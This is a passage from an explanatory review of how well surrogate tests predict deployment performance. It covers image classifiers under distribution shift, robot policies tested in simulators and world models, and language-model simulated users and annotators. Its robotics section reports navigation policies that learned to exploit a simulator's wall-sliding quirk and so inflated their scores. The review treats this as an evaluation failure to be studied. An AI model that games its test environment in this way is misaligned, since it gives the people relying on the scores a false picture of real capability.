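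The points fall closest to a straight line when both accuracies are converted with the probit transform (Φ⁻¹), which maps a percentage to a position on the bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. This stretches the top of the scale, where models have little room to improve. The R² values below measure how closely the points follow the line, and a value of 1 means that every point is on it.

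| Task | Shift | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | New photographs, similar procedure | 0.997 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Simulated fog | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | New camera locations | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 0.536 |
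| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

This makes many high correlations uninformative. If surrogate scores and deployment scores are each linearly related to ordinary accuracy, they are also linearly related to each other. A simulated-fog test would then correlate almost perfectly with results on new photographs, but the developer could have made the same forecast from the ordinary test score. Where ordinary accuracy already predicts deployment accuracy, a surrogate adds information only if it predicts the residuals, meaning which models will do better or worse in deployment than their ordinary accuracy predicts.

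Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of where the line comes from. Suppose there are two classes of data, centred at μ and −μ, with random noise of size σ around each centre. A linear classifier separates them along some direction θ, and its accuracy satisfies:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)

Now let the shift multiply the distance between the classes by α and the noise by γ, and also push the centres by an amount β in a random direction Δ. Substituting the new values gives:

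Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy) + (β/γσ) × θ·Δ/‖θ‖

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, and the second is the residual. When the data have many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction the classifier uses, so θ·Δ is tiny and all models fall close to the line.

The theory assumes that the shift is unrelated to what the models have learned. If the shift acts on a feature that some models use heavily and others ignore, θ·Δ is no longer small and the models scatter. The theory also requires the noise to keep the same shape. Miller and colleagues checked this on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Adding plain Gaussian noise gave an R² of 0.44, while adding noise with the same pattern of variation as the photographs gave 0.93.

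### When the line breaks or reverses

The tumour-detection data in WILDS are a well-known exception. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new one. Accuracy at familiar hospitals is therefore nearly useless for predicting accuracy at a new one, and a good surrogate would be very useful.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found that the relationship can reverse, so that models that do better on ordinary (in-distribution, or ID) data do worse on shifted (out-of-distribution, or OOD) data. They took ten networks that other researchers had trained on the tumour images and retrained the last layer of each many times, varying the random seed and the length of training. Among versions of the same network, those that did better at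 familiar hospitals often did worse at the new one. They also found inverse patterns, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this inverse pattern because of how those studies sampled models. The pattern disappeared when Teney's team plotted only models with the same training time and mixed all ten networks in one graph. The pattern makes model selection risky, because a team that keeps whichever version scores best on ordinary data will systematically discard the versions that would do best in deployment.

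An inverse pattern can arise when a feature, known as a spurious correlation or a shortcut, helps on ordinary data and misleads on shifted data. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to find collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the patients with the condition already had a chest tube as treatment, and the model learned to look for the tube. Relying more on tubes would raise its accuracy on similar X-rays but lower it on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

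Mislabelled training data can have a similar effect. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that label noise combined with nuisance features, which carry no information about the right answer, can make the correlation negative. The paper proves that these conditions can force a linear classifier to have a large error on shifted data.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that a benchmark showing accuracy on the line can't reveal which models rely on shortcuts, because models that exploit every correlation in the training data do well on it. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives the condition for a useful test: in the shifted data, the shortcut's correlation with the label must reverse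 or become much less reliable. The 2025 paper audits leading datasets and finds that most still show accuracy on the line. It recommends looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that break old correlations.

This is a strong argument against using such benchmarks to test for shortcuts. But if the change expected in deployment is a new camera that leaves all the useful correlations intact, a benchmark with a clean line may be the more realistic surrogate.

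A linear trend across a whole dataset can also hide the opposite trend in part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, used an optimization method to search shifted datasets for large subsets on which models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.86 overall, but −0.60 within a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 images.

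Because the method searches for negative correlations, it is unsurprising that it finds some. The paper therefore tests each subset on models that were not used in the search, and the correlation stays negative, even when those models have a different architecture. Random subsets keep the positive correlation, and the hardest images show almost no correlation. What the subsets represent is less clear. One group of lung conditions appears in 68% of the chosen X-rays and 61% of the full set, a real difference but too small for a hospital to identify which patients are at risk. The finding still gives developers a good reason to check important groups separately, because a positive correlation across all patients can fail to hold for some of them.

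### Choosing a model with held-out domains

Developers with data from several sources can use one source as a stand-in for the unfamiliar place where they will deploy. In leave-one-domain-out validation, a team with images from hospitals A, B and C trains three models with the same settings, each on two of the hospitals, and tests each model on the hospital left out of its training. The team averages the three scores to rate those settings, then repeats the process for other settings and keeps the ones with the best average.

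*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared this rule with two others. Training-domain validation sets aside part of each training hospital's data (20%, according to *SAND-mask*, 2021) and picks the settings that do best on that part. Test-domain validation uses data from the deployment hospital, which a real team usually won't have, so researchers treat it as an oracle. The paper's testbed, DomainBed, covers seven datasets and nine algorithms.

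Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that training-domain validation chose better models than leave-one-domain-out validation, the held-out surrogate, across multiple datasets and algorithms. A likely reason is that each model in the leave-one-out procedure trains on fewer domains than the final model, so their best settings may differ. They also found that ordinary training, which minimizes average error on the pooled data, matched the best specialized algorithms when implemented carefully. They argue that a domain generalization algorithm is incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose its settings, since a method that works only with the oracle is of little use to someone without it.

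Leave-one-domain-out validation can also fail because the available sources all share the same shortcut. Researchers often demonstrate this with ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour is linked to the correct label. The link is strong and positive in two domains (+90% and +80%) and reversed in a third (−90%). If a team has only the two positive domains, a model that relies on colour will pass whichever one is held out. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that when researchers added a fourth domain that was also positive (+70%), the worst score across domains remained far below the typical score. The two scores were much closer when the fourth domain was a second reversed one (−80%), so having at least one source that breaks the shortcut matters more than the number of sources.

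Recent evidence on model selection is similarly mixed. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested methods for removing shortcuts from trained models. On the Follicles image dataset, the researchers chose among corrected models by average accuracy over groups of images with and without the shortcut. When they knew the true groups, the model with the highest validation score also did best on the test data, although models with similar validation scores differed noticeably on the test and some did worse than the uncorrected model. When an automated tool guessed the groups, choosing by validation score worked about as well as choosing at random.

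### Models trained on web-scale data

Most of the classic results come from models trained on one curated dataset. Current models are trained on enormous collections of web data, and it is often impossible to tell whether a shift is new to them. On ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues found that pretraining on ten times more labelled photographs hardly helped, reducing error from 63.9% to 62.8%. For a larger network, pretraining on about a billion Instagram images reduced error from 57.5% to 24.2%. But Instagram contains many drawings and other artistic renditions, so the second model had probably already seen many images like those in ImageNet-R.

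*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tests this explanation directly. CLIP is a model that learns to match images with captions from the web and is known for handling unusual styles well. The researchers separated a huge web dataset into natural photographs and renditions, then trained CLIP on only one of them. Its performance on the other fell to about the level of models trained on ImageNet. CLIP's apparent robustness from scale therefore came largely from familiarity with the test domain. This suggests that more data, the exception in Taori and colleagues' study, may help mainly when it includes the conditions of deployment.

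The same uncertainty affects benchmark progress. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, warn that the usual evaluation procedure may leak information about the test data. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* examines whether newer methods are better or just start from stronger pretrained models. Vision-language models, which handle both images and text, also did well on the subsets from the 2025 aggregation study. Their ordinary and shifted accuracies were always positively correlated, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues decline to call this robustness. The models were not trained specifically on the "ordinary" data, so both sets may have been equally new to them, or both may have been in the web data they were trained on.

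In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) ran the best recent test for language models. They studied models that answer a question by finding a phrase in a passage. One known shortcut is to pick a phrase close to words that also appear in the question. To measure reliance on a shortcut, they split the ordinary test data into questions the shortcut can solve and questions it can't, and calculated the relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second. They then checked whether other question-answering datasets, which researchers commonly use as natural shifts, rank models in the same order as this measure.

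Only some of the held-out datasets ranked models in nearly the same order as the shortcut ranking. The ordinary test set's ranking agreed with it at 0.70 on Kendall's τ, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of models two rankings put in the same order. NewsQA, a dataset built from news articles, reached 0.75, but SearchQA reached only 0.25 and NaturalQuestions 0.09. Even NewsQA's ranking was wrong at the top, where the choice matters most. A developer who picked the best model by NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could end up with one that depends on shortcuts 23% more. This is partly because the datasets share shortcuts. A model trained on SearchQA relied on them about five times as much as one trained on the original data.

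As of late 2026, natural data are not automatically a better surrogate than ordinary test data, and ordinary training remains hard to beat. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still cites DomainBed for the second claim. It also repeats a useful distinction between diversity shift, where the new inputs look unlike anything in training, and correlation shift, where familiar shortcuts weaken or reverse. A surrogate for one may be useless for the other, so developers need to decide which they expect. The studies of language models cover fairly small question-answering systems, so applying their results to a current chatbot requires extrapolation.

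### Comparing residuals

A team that has real deployment results for some past models can test its surrogate as follows:

1. Measure every model on ordinary data, on the surrogate and on labelled data from deployment. Include models with the kinds of technique the team wants to judge.
2. Apply the probit transform. Using only standard models, fit one line from ordinary to surrogate accuracy and another from ordinary to deployment accuracy.
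3. For each remaining model, subtract the accuracy that each line predicts from the accuracy the model achieved. This gives a surrogate residual and a deployment residual.
4. Plot the two residuals against each other and calculate their correlation. Also check whether each technique raised deployment accuracy itself, to catch those that improve the residual by damaging ordinary performance.

The invented example below omits the transform to keep the arithmetic simple. Standard models lose 10 points on the surrogate and 20 in deployment. Each of the four models uses a different robustness technique.

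| Model | Ordinary | Surrogate | Deployment | Surrogate residual | Deployment residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 85 | 70 | +5 | 0 |
| Q | 85 | 75 | 69 | 0 | +4 |
| R | 80 | 76 | 61 | +6 | +1 |
| S | 75 | 64 | 54 | −1 | −1 |

The surrogate scores correlate with the deployment scores at 0.86, but the residuals correlate at −0.13. A team that used the surrogate to choose a technique would pick the one in model R, which gains 1 point in deployment, over the one in model Q, which gains 4.

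Real residuals are often only one or two percentage points, so this comparison needs large test sets. With 1,000 deployment images and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so noise could hide a good surrogate. As with raw gaps, the team should use a separate ordinary sample for each line. If it has enough data, it should repeat the comparison for important groups, such as patients with a particular condition.

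Labels are often the main expense, but *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) estimates accuracy on shifted data without labelling it, from how often pairs of models give the same answer. When models' accuracy on shifted data is linearly related to their accuracy on the original data, their agreement usually follows a similar line. *ODP-Bench* (2025) collects 29 datasets with synthetic and natural shifts for testing such methods, since earlier studies had tried them on only a few. But forecasts that depend on the line are least reliable for shifts like the one in the tumour data, so a team that suspects a shortcut will still have to pay for some labels.

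## Testing robot policies in simulators

Robotics has a longer record of paired evaluation than most areas of AI, because the same policy can attempt the same task in a simulator and on a robot. The gap between the two scores depends heavily on where the policy was trained. A policy trained in a simulator can learn to exploit the simulator's errors, which makes its simulated score too high. A policy trained on recordings of real robots has never seen the simulator's slightly unrealistic images, so its simulated score may be too low.

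### A robot in a scanned room

Kadian and colleagues studied models that steer a wheeled robot to a given point, using mainly its camera. They set up cardboard obstacles in three arrangements in a 6.5 by 10 metre room, scanned each arrangement with a 3D camera, and loaded the scans into Habitat, a navigation simulator. They tested nine models, all trained in Habitat on other buildings, on the same five routes through each arrangement. They ran each model three times per route in the simulated replica and three times in the real room. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours, while the simulated runs took less than a minute.

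The researchers began with the settings of a 2019 competition held entirely in Habitat. Simulated and real success rates correlated at only 0.18. Nearly all the models reached the goal almost every time in the simulator, but their real success rates varied widely. The correlation was 0.60 for SPL, a score that gives more credit for reaching the goal by a short path. Even by that score, the simulator ranked 9 of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order, so the competition might have had a different winner on real robots.

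Much of the problem came from Habitat letting the simulated robot slide along a wall after hitting it, instead of stopping. Many simulators and video games do this to make steering smoother for people. The models had learned by trial and error to drive into obstacles and slide around them. The software measured each slide as a straight line, even where that line passed through a wall, so some measured paths were shorter than the shortest possible route. The real robot stops when its bumper touches something, so these shortcuts failed.

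Kadian and colleagues then tried 22 versions of the simulator, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best version had no sliding and no random error. With it, the correlation rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL, and the number of misordered pairs fell to 5. The average difference between simulated and real SPL, based on the paper's table of results, also fell from 0.14 to 0.05. One model that navigated by ordinary colour images had scored 0.80 in the competition's simulator and 0.61 in the room. Without sliding, its simulated score was 0.64.

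The two final correlations are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the settings using the same nine models. The best simulator had perfectly precise movements, which is odd because real robots move imprecisely. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their model of the movement errors did not match the real ones. Modeling a real source of error incorrectly can make a simulator less predictive than leaving it out. Small flaws in the scan also mattered. Deleting 5% of the triangles that make up the 3D model lowered the correlation by 23%.

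### Held-out simulators

Testing a policy in a simulator it did not train in is an easier way to catch this kind of exploitation. If the policy relies on a quirk of its training simulator, its score should fall in a simulator without that quirk. Ligot's pseudo-reality uses the same idea.

Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, tested whether policies' scores under unseen simulated conditions predict their scores on a real robot. The policies moved a robotic finger to a cube. Each policy's view of the scene came from an encoder, a network that compresses a camera image into ten numbers. The encoders were trained on simulated images of cubes in eight colours, and the policies were trained in simulation with four of those colours. The researchers then tested the policies on the other four colours, on colours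 new to the encoders as well, and on a real finger with a red cube.

A policy's score in training predicted its score on the four colours that only the encoder had seen, but not its score on colours that were new to both the policy and the encoder. The score on these completely new colours correlated with real performance across 960 policies and more than 2,000 real episodes. A likely reason is that real camera images are also new to an encoder trained on simulated ones, so the new colours reproduced the difficulty that policies face in deployment.

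For a test that needs even less computation, the researchers trained a small network to predict facts such as the cube's position from the encoder's ten numbers, then measured its errors on labelled real images. Encoders that did well on this test tended to produce policies that worked on the real finger. Training one of the reaching policies takes about 1,000 times as much computation as training the small network, so a team could discard bad encoders before training any policies. However, the evidence comes from one robot and one easy task, and the 960 policies shared 96 encoders.

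Researchers at OpenAI developed a forecast that uses recordings of a real robot but needs no real trials of the new policy. Zhang, Plappert and Zaremba (2020), in *Predicting Sim-to-Real Transfer of RL Policies with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, trained a second network alongside each policy, in the same simulated conditions. Given the current state s_t and the action a_t, this network assigns a probability to each possible change in the state, Δs_t. The researchers then ran it on a fixed set of recordings from a real robot hand and calculated:

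transfer metric = −(1/T) × Σ_t log P(Δs_t | s_t, a_t)

Here T is the number of recorded steps. A high value means the real hand often moved in ways the network predicted were unlikely. The method assumes that a policy trained in the same simulations will be equally unprepared for those movements.

Zhang and colleagues first tried the metric on simulated environments, where trials are easy to run. The policy's task was to turn a block in the robot's hand to a series of target positions. The researchers set the physical parameters at their calibrated values, at random within the training range, or at the ends of that range. They combined each of these settings with no extra effects, with delayed and noisy actions, or with both of those plus wind, slack in the motors and a block that sometimes sticks. Across the nine resulting environments, one of which was the training environment, the metric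 and the policy's performance fell almost exactly on a straight line. Each point on the line is an environment, so this result can't show which of several policies is best.

The tests on the real hand compared eight policies saved at different points in three training runs, with 20 episodes for each policy.

| Run | Days of training | Transfer metric (lower is better) | Average successful turns |
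|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 80.7 | 1.55 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 61.6 | 3.35 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 59.4 | 3.95 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 58.6 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 58.8 | 3.70 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 73.7 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 59.0 | 3.15 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 63.0 | 2.55 |

Across the eight policies, the metric correlates with the number of successful turns at −0.92. Days of training correlate with the number of successful turns at 0.75, so the metric seems to add something to a prediction based on training time alone. In run 3, the metric correctly predicted a late decline, although the drop from 3.15 to 2.55 successful turns could easily be chance (p = 0.43).

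The metric was less precise for some older policies that OpenAI had already tested on the hand. Two of them had almost identical values, 59.4 and 59.5, but one averaged 30.7 successful turns and the other 16.5. A team could use the metric to reject policies that are badly unprepared for the real hand, but can't rely on it to pick the best of several good ones.

### SIMPLER

Many newer policies for robot arms learn from recordings of people operating real robots. Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of two common robot setups, to evaluate these policies. To match the movements, they replayed recorded commands and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the arm followed nearly the same path as the real one. To match the appearance, they pasted a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and copied real colours and textures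 onto the objects and the arm.

The visual fixes worked only in combination. In a test on opening and closing drawers, simulated and real success rates differed by an average of 27 percentage points without the fixes and 14 points with all of them. With realistic textures but no real background, the difference grew to 33 points. Li and colleagues suspect that policies have trouble when parts of a scene look inconsistent.

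The main comparison covered about 1,500 episodes. For six policies on one of the robots, simulated and real success rates had an average correlation of 0.924 over three tasks, with an MMRV (a measure of how severe the ranking mistakes are) of 0.056. A common alternative is to measure how closely a policy's actions match those of human operators in recordings it was not trained on. That error measure had a correlation of only 0.308, so SIMPLER was a large improvement for developers who can't run real trials.

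SIMPLER also provides a rare direct comparison of a surrogate gap with a deployment gap. Li and colleagues changed the table's surface and measured how much success rates fell for two policies. New plain colours lowered them by an average of 2 points in the simulator and 4 points in reality, while new patterned surfaces lowered them by 24 points in the simulator and 25 in reality. The simulator therefore predicted which change was more harmful and roughly how large each drop would be.

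The researchers then used the simulator to make a new prediction. A policy called Octo-Base never succeeded when the simulated arm had its original colours, but succeeded in 29% of attempts with one set of corrected colours. Another policy, RT-1-X, was less sensitive to the colours. The researchers wrapped the real arm in gift paper to test whether the same difference would appear, and it did. This is stronger evidence than a correlation with results they already had, because the simulator's prediction could have been wrong.

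### The 2026 re-test

In June 2026, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* tested SIMPLER again with five newer policies, along with two other simulators, VLA-Arena and REALM. The policies were vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Three, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5, come from the company Physical Intelligence, and the other two are versions of Nvidia's GR00T.

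The researchers set up nine tabletop tasks, such as putting a banana in a box, in the simulators and on a real arm. They varied each task in four ways: changing the lighting or blurring the image (vision), moving the objects (layout), rewording the instruction (language), or using objects the policy had not handled before (which the paper calls "behavior"). They ran 11,800 simulated rollouts (single attempts at a task) and 1,115 real ones. The table gives Spearman's ρ between the simulated and real rankings of the five policies.

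| Simulator | Vision | Layout | Language | New objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | not tested | 0.40 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.575 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

SIMPLER's average Pearson correlation was 0.402, compared with 0.924 in the original study, and its MMRV had risen from 0.056 to 0.128.

The order of the other two simulators is much less certain. REALM's lead over VLA-Arena comes entirely from the vision tests. On the other three kinds of change, VLA-Arena averages 0.77 and REALM 0.73. Both simulators ranked π0.5 first under every kind of change, which was correct for three of the four, so a developer who only wanted the best policy would have done equally well with either. The researchers had also changed REALM's layout test to move the target object as well as the surrounding objects. The original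 moved only the surrounding objects, so a policy could pass by repeating a memorized movement.

Five policies are too few to estimate correlations precisely. The real rankings are also uncertain, because each policy had only five real rollouts per task and kind of change. Each real success rate is therefore based on at most 45 rollouts, with a standard error of up to about 7 percentage points. All the real trials used one type of arm on tabletop tasks. The paper warns against treating its results as a definitive ranking of simulators or policies.

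### Why SIMPLER's validation did not carry over

The original study included some very weak policies. One, from the very beginning of training, picked up a drink can in 13% of real attempts, while the best policies succeeded in about 90%. Over such a wide range, even a rough simulator's results can correlate highly with real results. The re-test included no barely trained policies, so the correlation was likely to fall somewhat.

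But this can't explain all of it, because on the language tests SIMPLER made large mistakes in ranking policies that clearly differ in reality. Its MMRV was 0.226, which means that each policy's worst ranking mistake involved, on average, another policy whose real success rate differed by about 23 points.

Most newer policies use both a fixed camera and one on the robot's wrist, which moves with the arm. SIMPLER's background is a flat photograph taken from one position, so it can't provide a realistic view from a moving camera. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) excluded SIMPLER from its comparison for this reason.

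The re-test also used a different robot platform, DROID, and its own tasks, whereas Li and colleagues had tuned SIMPLER to copy two particular setups in detail. The re-test did not vary the policies, cameras and robots separately, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

Schultzberg's assumption about offline software tests also applies to simulators. Past cases support a forecast only if the new case comes from the same population. A developer who finds a simulator with a published correlation of 0.92 should check whether the policies behind that figure used the same cameras as the policies to be compared and covered a similar range of ability.

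### Realistic failures

The re-test also examined whether the simulators make policies fail for the same reasons as in reality. Let S_d be a policy's success rate under one kind of change, d, and let S_max and S_min be its highest and lowest success rates over all the kinds tested. The policy's sensitivity to d is:

I_d = (S_max − S_d) / (S_max − S_min)

The least damaging change scores 0 and the most damaging scores 1. Suppose a policy succeeds in 60% of attempts with altered lighting, 50% with reworded instructions, 40% with moved objects and 20% with new objects. Its sensitivities are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The calculation removes the overall level of success, so sensitivities can be compared between a difficult simulator and an easier real task. The table shows the averages over the five policies.

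| | Vision | Language | Layout | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.67 | not tested |

On the real robot, new objects reduced every policy's performance more than any other change did. REALM reproduced this and was the only simulator to rank all four changes correctly. In VLA-Arena, moving the objects reduced performance most, and new objects had relatively little effect. A team that relied on VLA-Arena might therefore focus on making its policy cope with moved objects, even though new objects would cause more failures in deployment.

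The paper found that the simulators that ranked the policies more accurately also had more realistic sensitivities, and it concludes that good simulators make policies fail in realistic ways. That is plausible, but the comparison covers only three simulators. Even if the two qualities were unrelated, the two rankings of the simulators would match one time in six.

The measure rescales each policy's results to run from 0 to 1, even if the best and worst success rates differ by only a few points, mostly by chance. Testers should therefore also report the actual drops in success, as Li and colleagues did for the table surfaces.

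The researchers also tested whether mismatched objects could explain the differences between simulators. In one REALM task, they replaced the banana with corn, a courgette, a hot dog, a carrot and a cucumber. The success rates changed, but the policies' ranking did not. The researchers infer that the simulator's general realism matters more than an exact match between objects, though this is a lot to conclude from one task.

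### Light fine-tuning in the simulator

When a policy trained only on real images is tested in a simulator, its score depends on both its skill and its sensitivity to the simulator's appearance. That sensitivity varies between policies, so a difference in scores may not reflect a difference in skill. A small amount of training in the simulator can reduce this problem.

The researchers who ran the re-test recorded a few demonstrations of each REALM task by operating the simulated robot. They then fine-tuned every policy on these recordings, training it for a short time longer, and repeated the simulated tests. The average Spearman correlation with the real rankings rose from 0.700 to 0.875, and MMRV halved from 0.030 to 0.015. The average error between the simulated and real sensitivities fell from 0.110 to 0.041.

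Fine-tuning made some of Physical Intelligence's policies worse at stacking cubes in the simulator. The correlations still improved, because fine-tuning is meant to put the policies on an equal footing, which does not require higher scores.

Fine-tuning on simulated demonstrations helps only up to a point. Five demonstrations per task improved several measures, and ten gave the best results. With twenty, the ranking of the policies was still reasonable, but the sensitivities matched reality less well than without any fine-tuning. The researchers think the policies had begun to memorize the simulated tasks. A policy that has memorized a task may carry on as usual when someone rewords the instruction, so testing it in the simulator no longer shows that the new wording would confuse it on a real robot. This resembles the sliding problem in Habitat, where training in the simulator also made the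 simulator a worse test.

Jain and colleagues reached similar conclusions with PolaRiS, a system that turns a short video of a real place into a simulated one. It represents the scene as many small coloured discs, a technique called Gaussian splatting, and can draw a realistic view from any angle, including that of a wrist camera. An AI model creates the movable objects from photographs, and an ordinary physics simulator computes how everything moves. Building a new scene takes a person less than 20 minutes.

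Without fine-tuning, PolaRiS could not rank policies reliably, even though its scenes look realistic to people. A test that combined real movements with simulated images indicated that small visual differences were the main cause. The researchers then fine-tuned every policy on about 350 simulated demonstrations, mixed with its original training data. The demonstrations came from 15 scenes that shared no objects or tasks with the six test scenes. This worked about as well as fine-tuning on demonstrations from the test scenes, so a team can fine-tune a policy once and evaluate it in many new scenes. As in REALM, fine-tuning for too long lowered the correlation.

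The 2025 preprint reported an average correlation of 0.9 between simulated and real performance, and 0.81 in the worst of the six scenes. In the version published in 2026, Jain and colleagues used 600 real rollouts and more than 93,000 simulated ones, and found an average correlation of 0.83. They compared the fine-tuned policies in the simulator with the original policies on the real robot. Developers need this comparison because people will use the original policy.

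PolaRiS scores also had a 0.98 correlation with scores from RoboArena, a large benchmark that runs policies on real robots. PolaRiS cautions that its scenes cover only a small part of what RoboArena tests. Soft objects and complicated contact, for example, remain hard to simulate.

The preprint also tested LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark whose scenes are not copies of real places. After training on its tasks, nearly all the policies succeeded in 90 to 95% of them, although their performance on the real robot ranged from poor to good. Habitat's success scores also did not reflect real performance well before the researchers turned off sliding.

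### Learned world models

A conventional simulator computes motion from equations engineers wrote. A world model is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what the robot's cameras will show after each action. To test a policy, researchers give the world model a starting image and let the policy choose an action. The model generates the next image, the policy chooses another action based on it, and the process repeats. A person or another AI model then watches the generated video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

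*RoboWorld* (2026) used this method to repeat RoboArena evaluations for eight policies, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. Its scores correlated with the real leaderboard at 0.989, and its rankings at 0.970. The evaluation took 100 hours on a single high-end chip. The correlation was higher when the trials covered a wider variety of places and tasks, which is a reason for a team with a fixed budget to spread its trials across many scenes.

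*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a similar correlation, 0.983, for six policies and another world model. In that test, the world model received the first image and each policy's whole sequence of actions. The policy did not react to the generated images, so errors in them could not affect its actions. RoboWorld's test is closer to how a developer would use a world model to test a new policy.

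Other results are less encouraging. Jain and colleagues had people score videos generated by an open world model called Ctrl-World. The model often generated impossible events when the robot touched an object, and it clearly misranked the policies, with an MMRV of 0.22. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), an improved model ranked policies better than an existing one, but both made the tasks easier than they were in reality. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations for four policies and their earlier versions, but it took the starting positions from the same distribution as the world model's training data, so results from unfamiliar starting positions could be worse.

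*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot behaviour, uses "outcome preservation" to mean that a generated rollout ends in the same success or failure as the real one would have. A world model can lack this property even when its scores correlate perfectly with real success rates. Suppose it turns half of all real failures into successes. Policies that really succeed in 80%, 60% and 40% of attempts will score 90%, 80% and 70%. The correlation is 1, but a company that needs a success rate of at least 70% would approve all three policies when only the first meets that requirement.

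Even the ranking is reliable only if the world model's error is the same for every policy. Suppose a fourth policy succeeds in 30% of real attempts and grips objects in a way that was rare in the world model's training data. If the model shows 80% of this policy's failures as successes, the policy will score 86% and rank second of the four, although it is really the worst. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that gets into new situations or exploits an error in the model. Before trusting a world model's score for an unusual policy, a developer should run at least a few of the same trials on the real robot and compare the outcomes one by one.

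## Testing with simulated users and annotators

Developers use language models as simulated users, which talk to the system under test, and as simulated annotators, which judge its outputs.

### How a simulated user works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a customer-service benchmark with 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. Each task has an instruction that only the model playing the user sees. In one task, the model plays Mei Davis, who is in debt, sad and very brief in her replies. She wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to know both amounts.

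The test then runs as a loop:

1. The user model writes an opening message based on its instruction.
2. The agent, which has the shop's policy but not the instruction, looks up orders, changes them or replies.
3. The software adds the agent's reply to the user model's chat history, and the user model writes the next message. It never sees what the agent does in the database.
4. When the user model writes a stop signal, the software checks that the database matches the one correct outcome and that the agent's messages contain the required facts. For Mei Davis, the agent must have returned only the bottle and mentioned the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

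Automatic scoring needs a single correct outcome, so Yao and colleagues revised each instruction until repeated runs showed no ambiguity. As a result, the simulated customer has a precise goal, which many real customers don't.

The user model also makes mistakes. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a follow-up, checked conversations by hand and found user-model error rates of 40% in the shop setting and 47% in the airline setting. These include errors that made the task impossible to complete, at rates of 12% and 13%. The overall error rate was only 16% in a new telecom setting that restricts what the simulated user can do. Developers should therefore read some failed conversations before attributing the failures to the agent.

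### Comparing training methods with simulated feedback

Chatbot developers often show people two replies, ask which is better, and train the model on the answers. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models could supply these choices at about a fiftieth of the cost. Their models are long out of date, but the study is still a rare test of whether a surrogate predicts which methods work.

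The experiment used several training methods to improve one small model. In one version, simulated annotators supplied the feedback and judged the results, while in the other, people did both. Each score below is the percentage of comparisons in which the judges preferred the model's reply to a fixed older model's reply. Gains are relative to the starting model.

| Method | Simulated score | Human score | Simulated gain | Human gain |
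|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.7 | 44.3 | | |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 46.8 | 55.1 | +10.1 | +10.8 |
| Best of 1,024 replies | 45.0 | 50.7 | +8.3 | +6.4 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9 | 45.7 | +5.2 | +1.4 |
| More example answers, no feedback | 39.2 | 40.7 | +2.5 | −3.6 |
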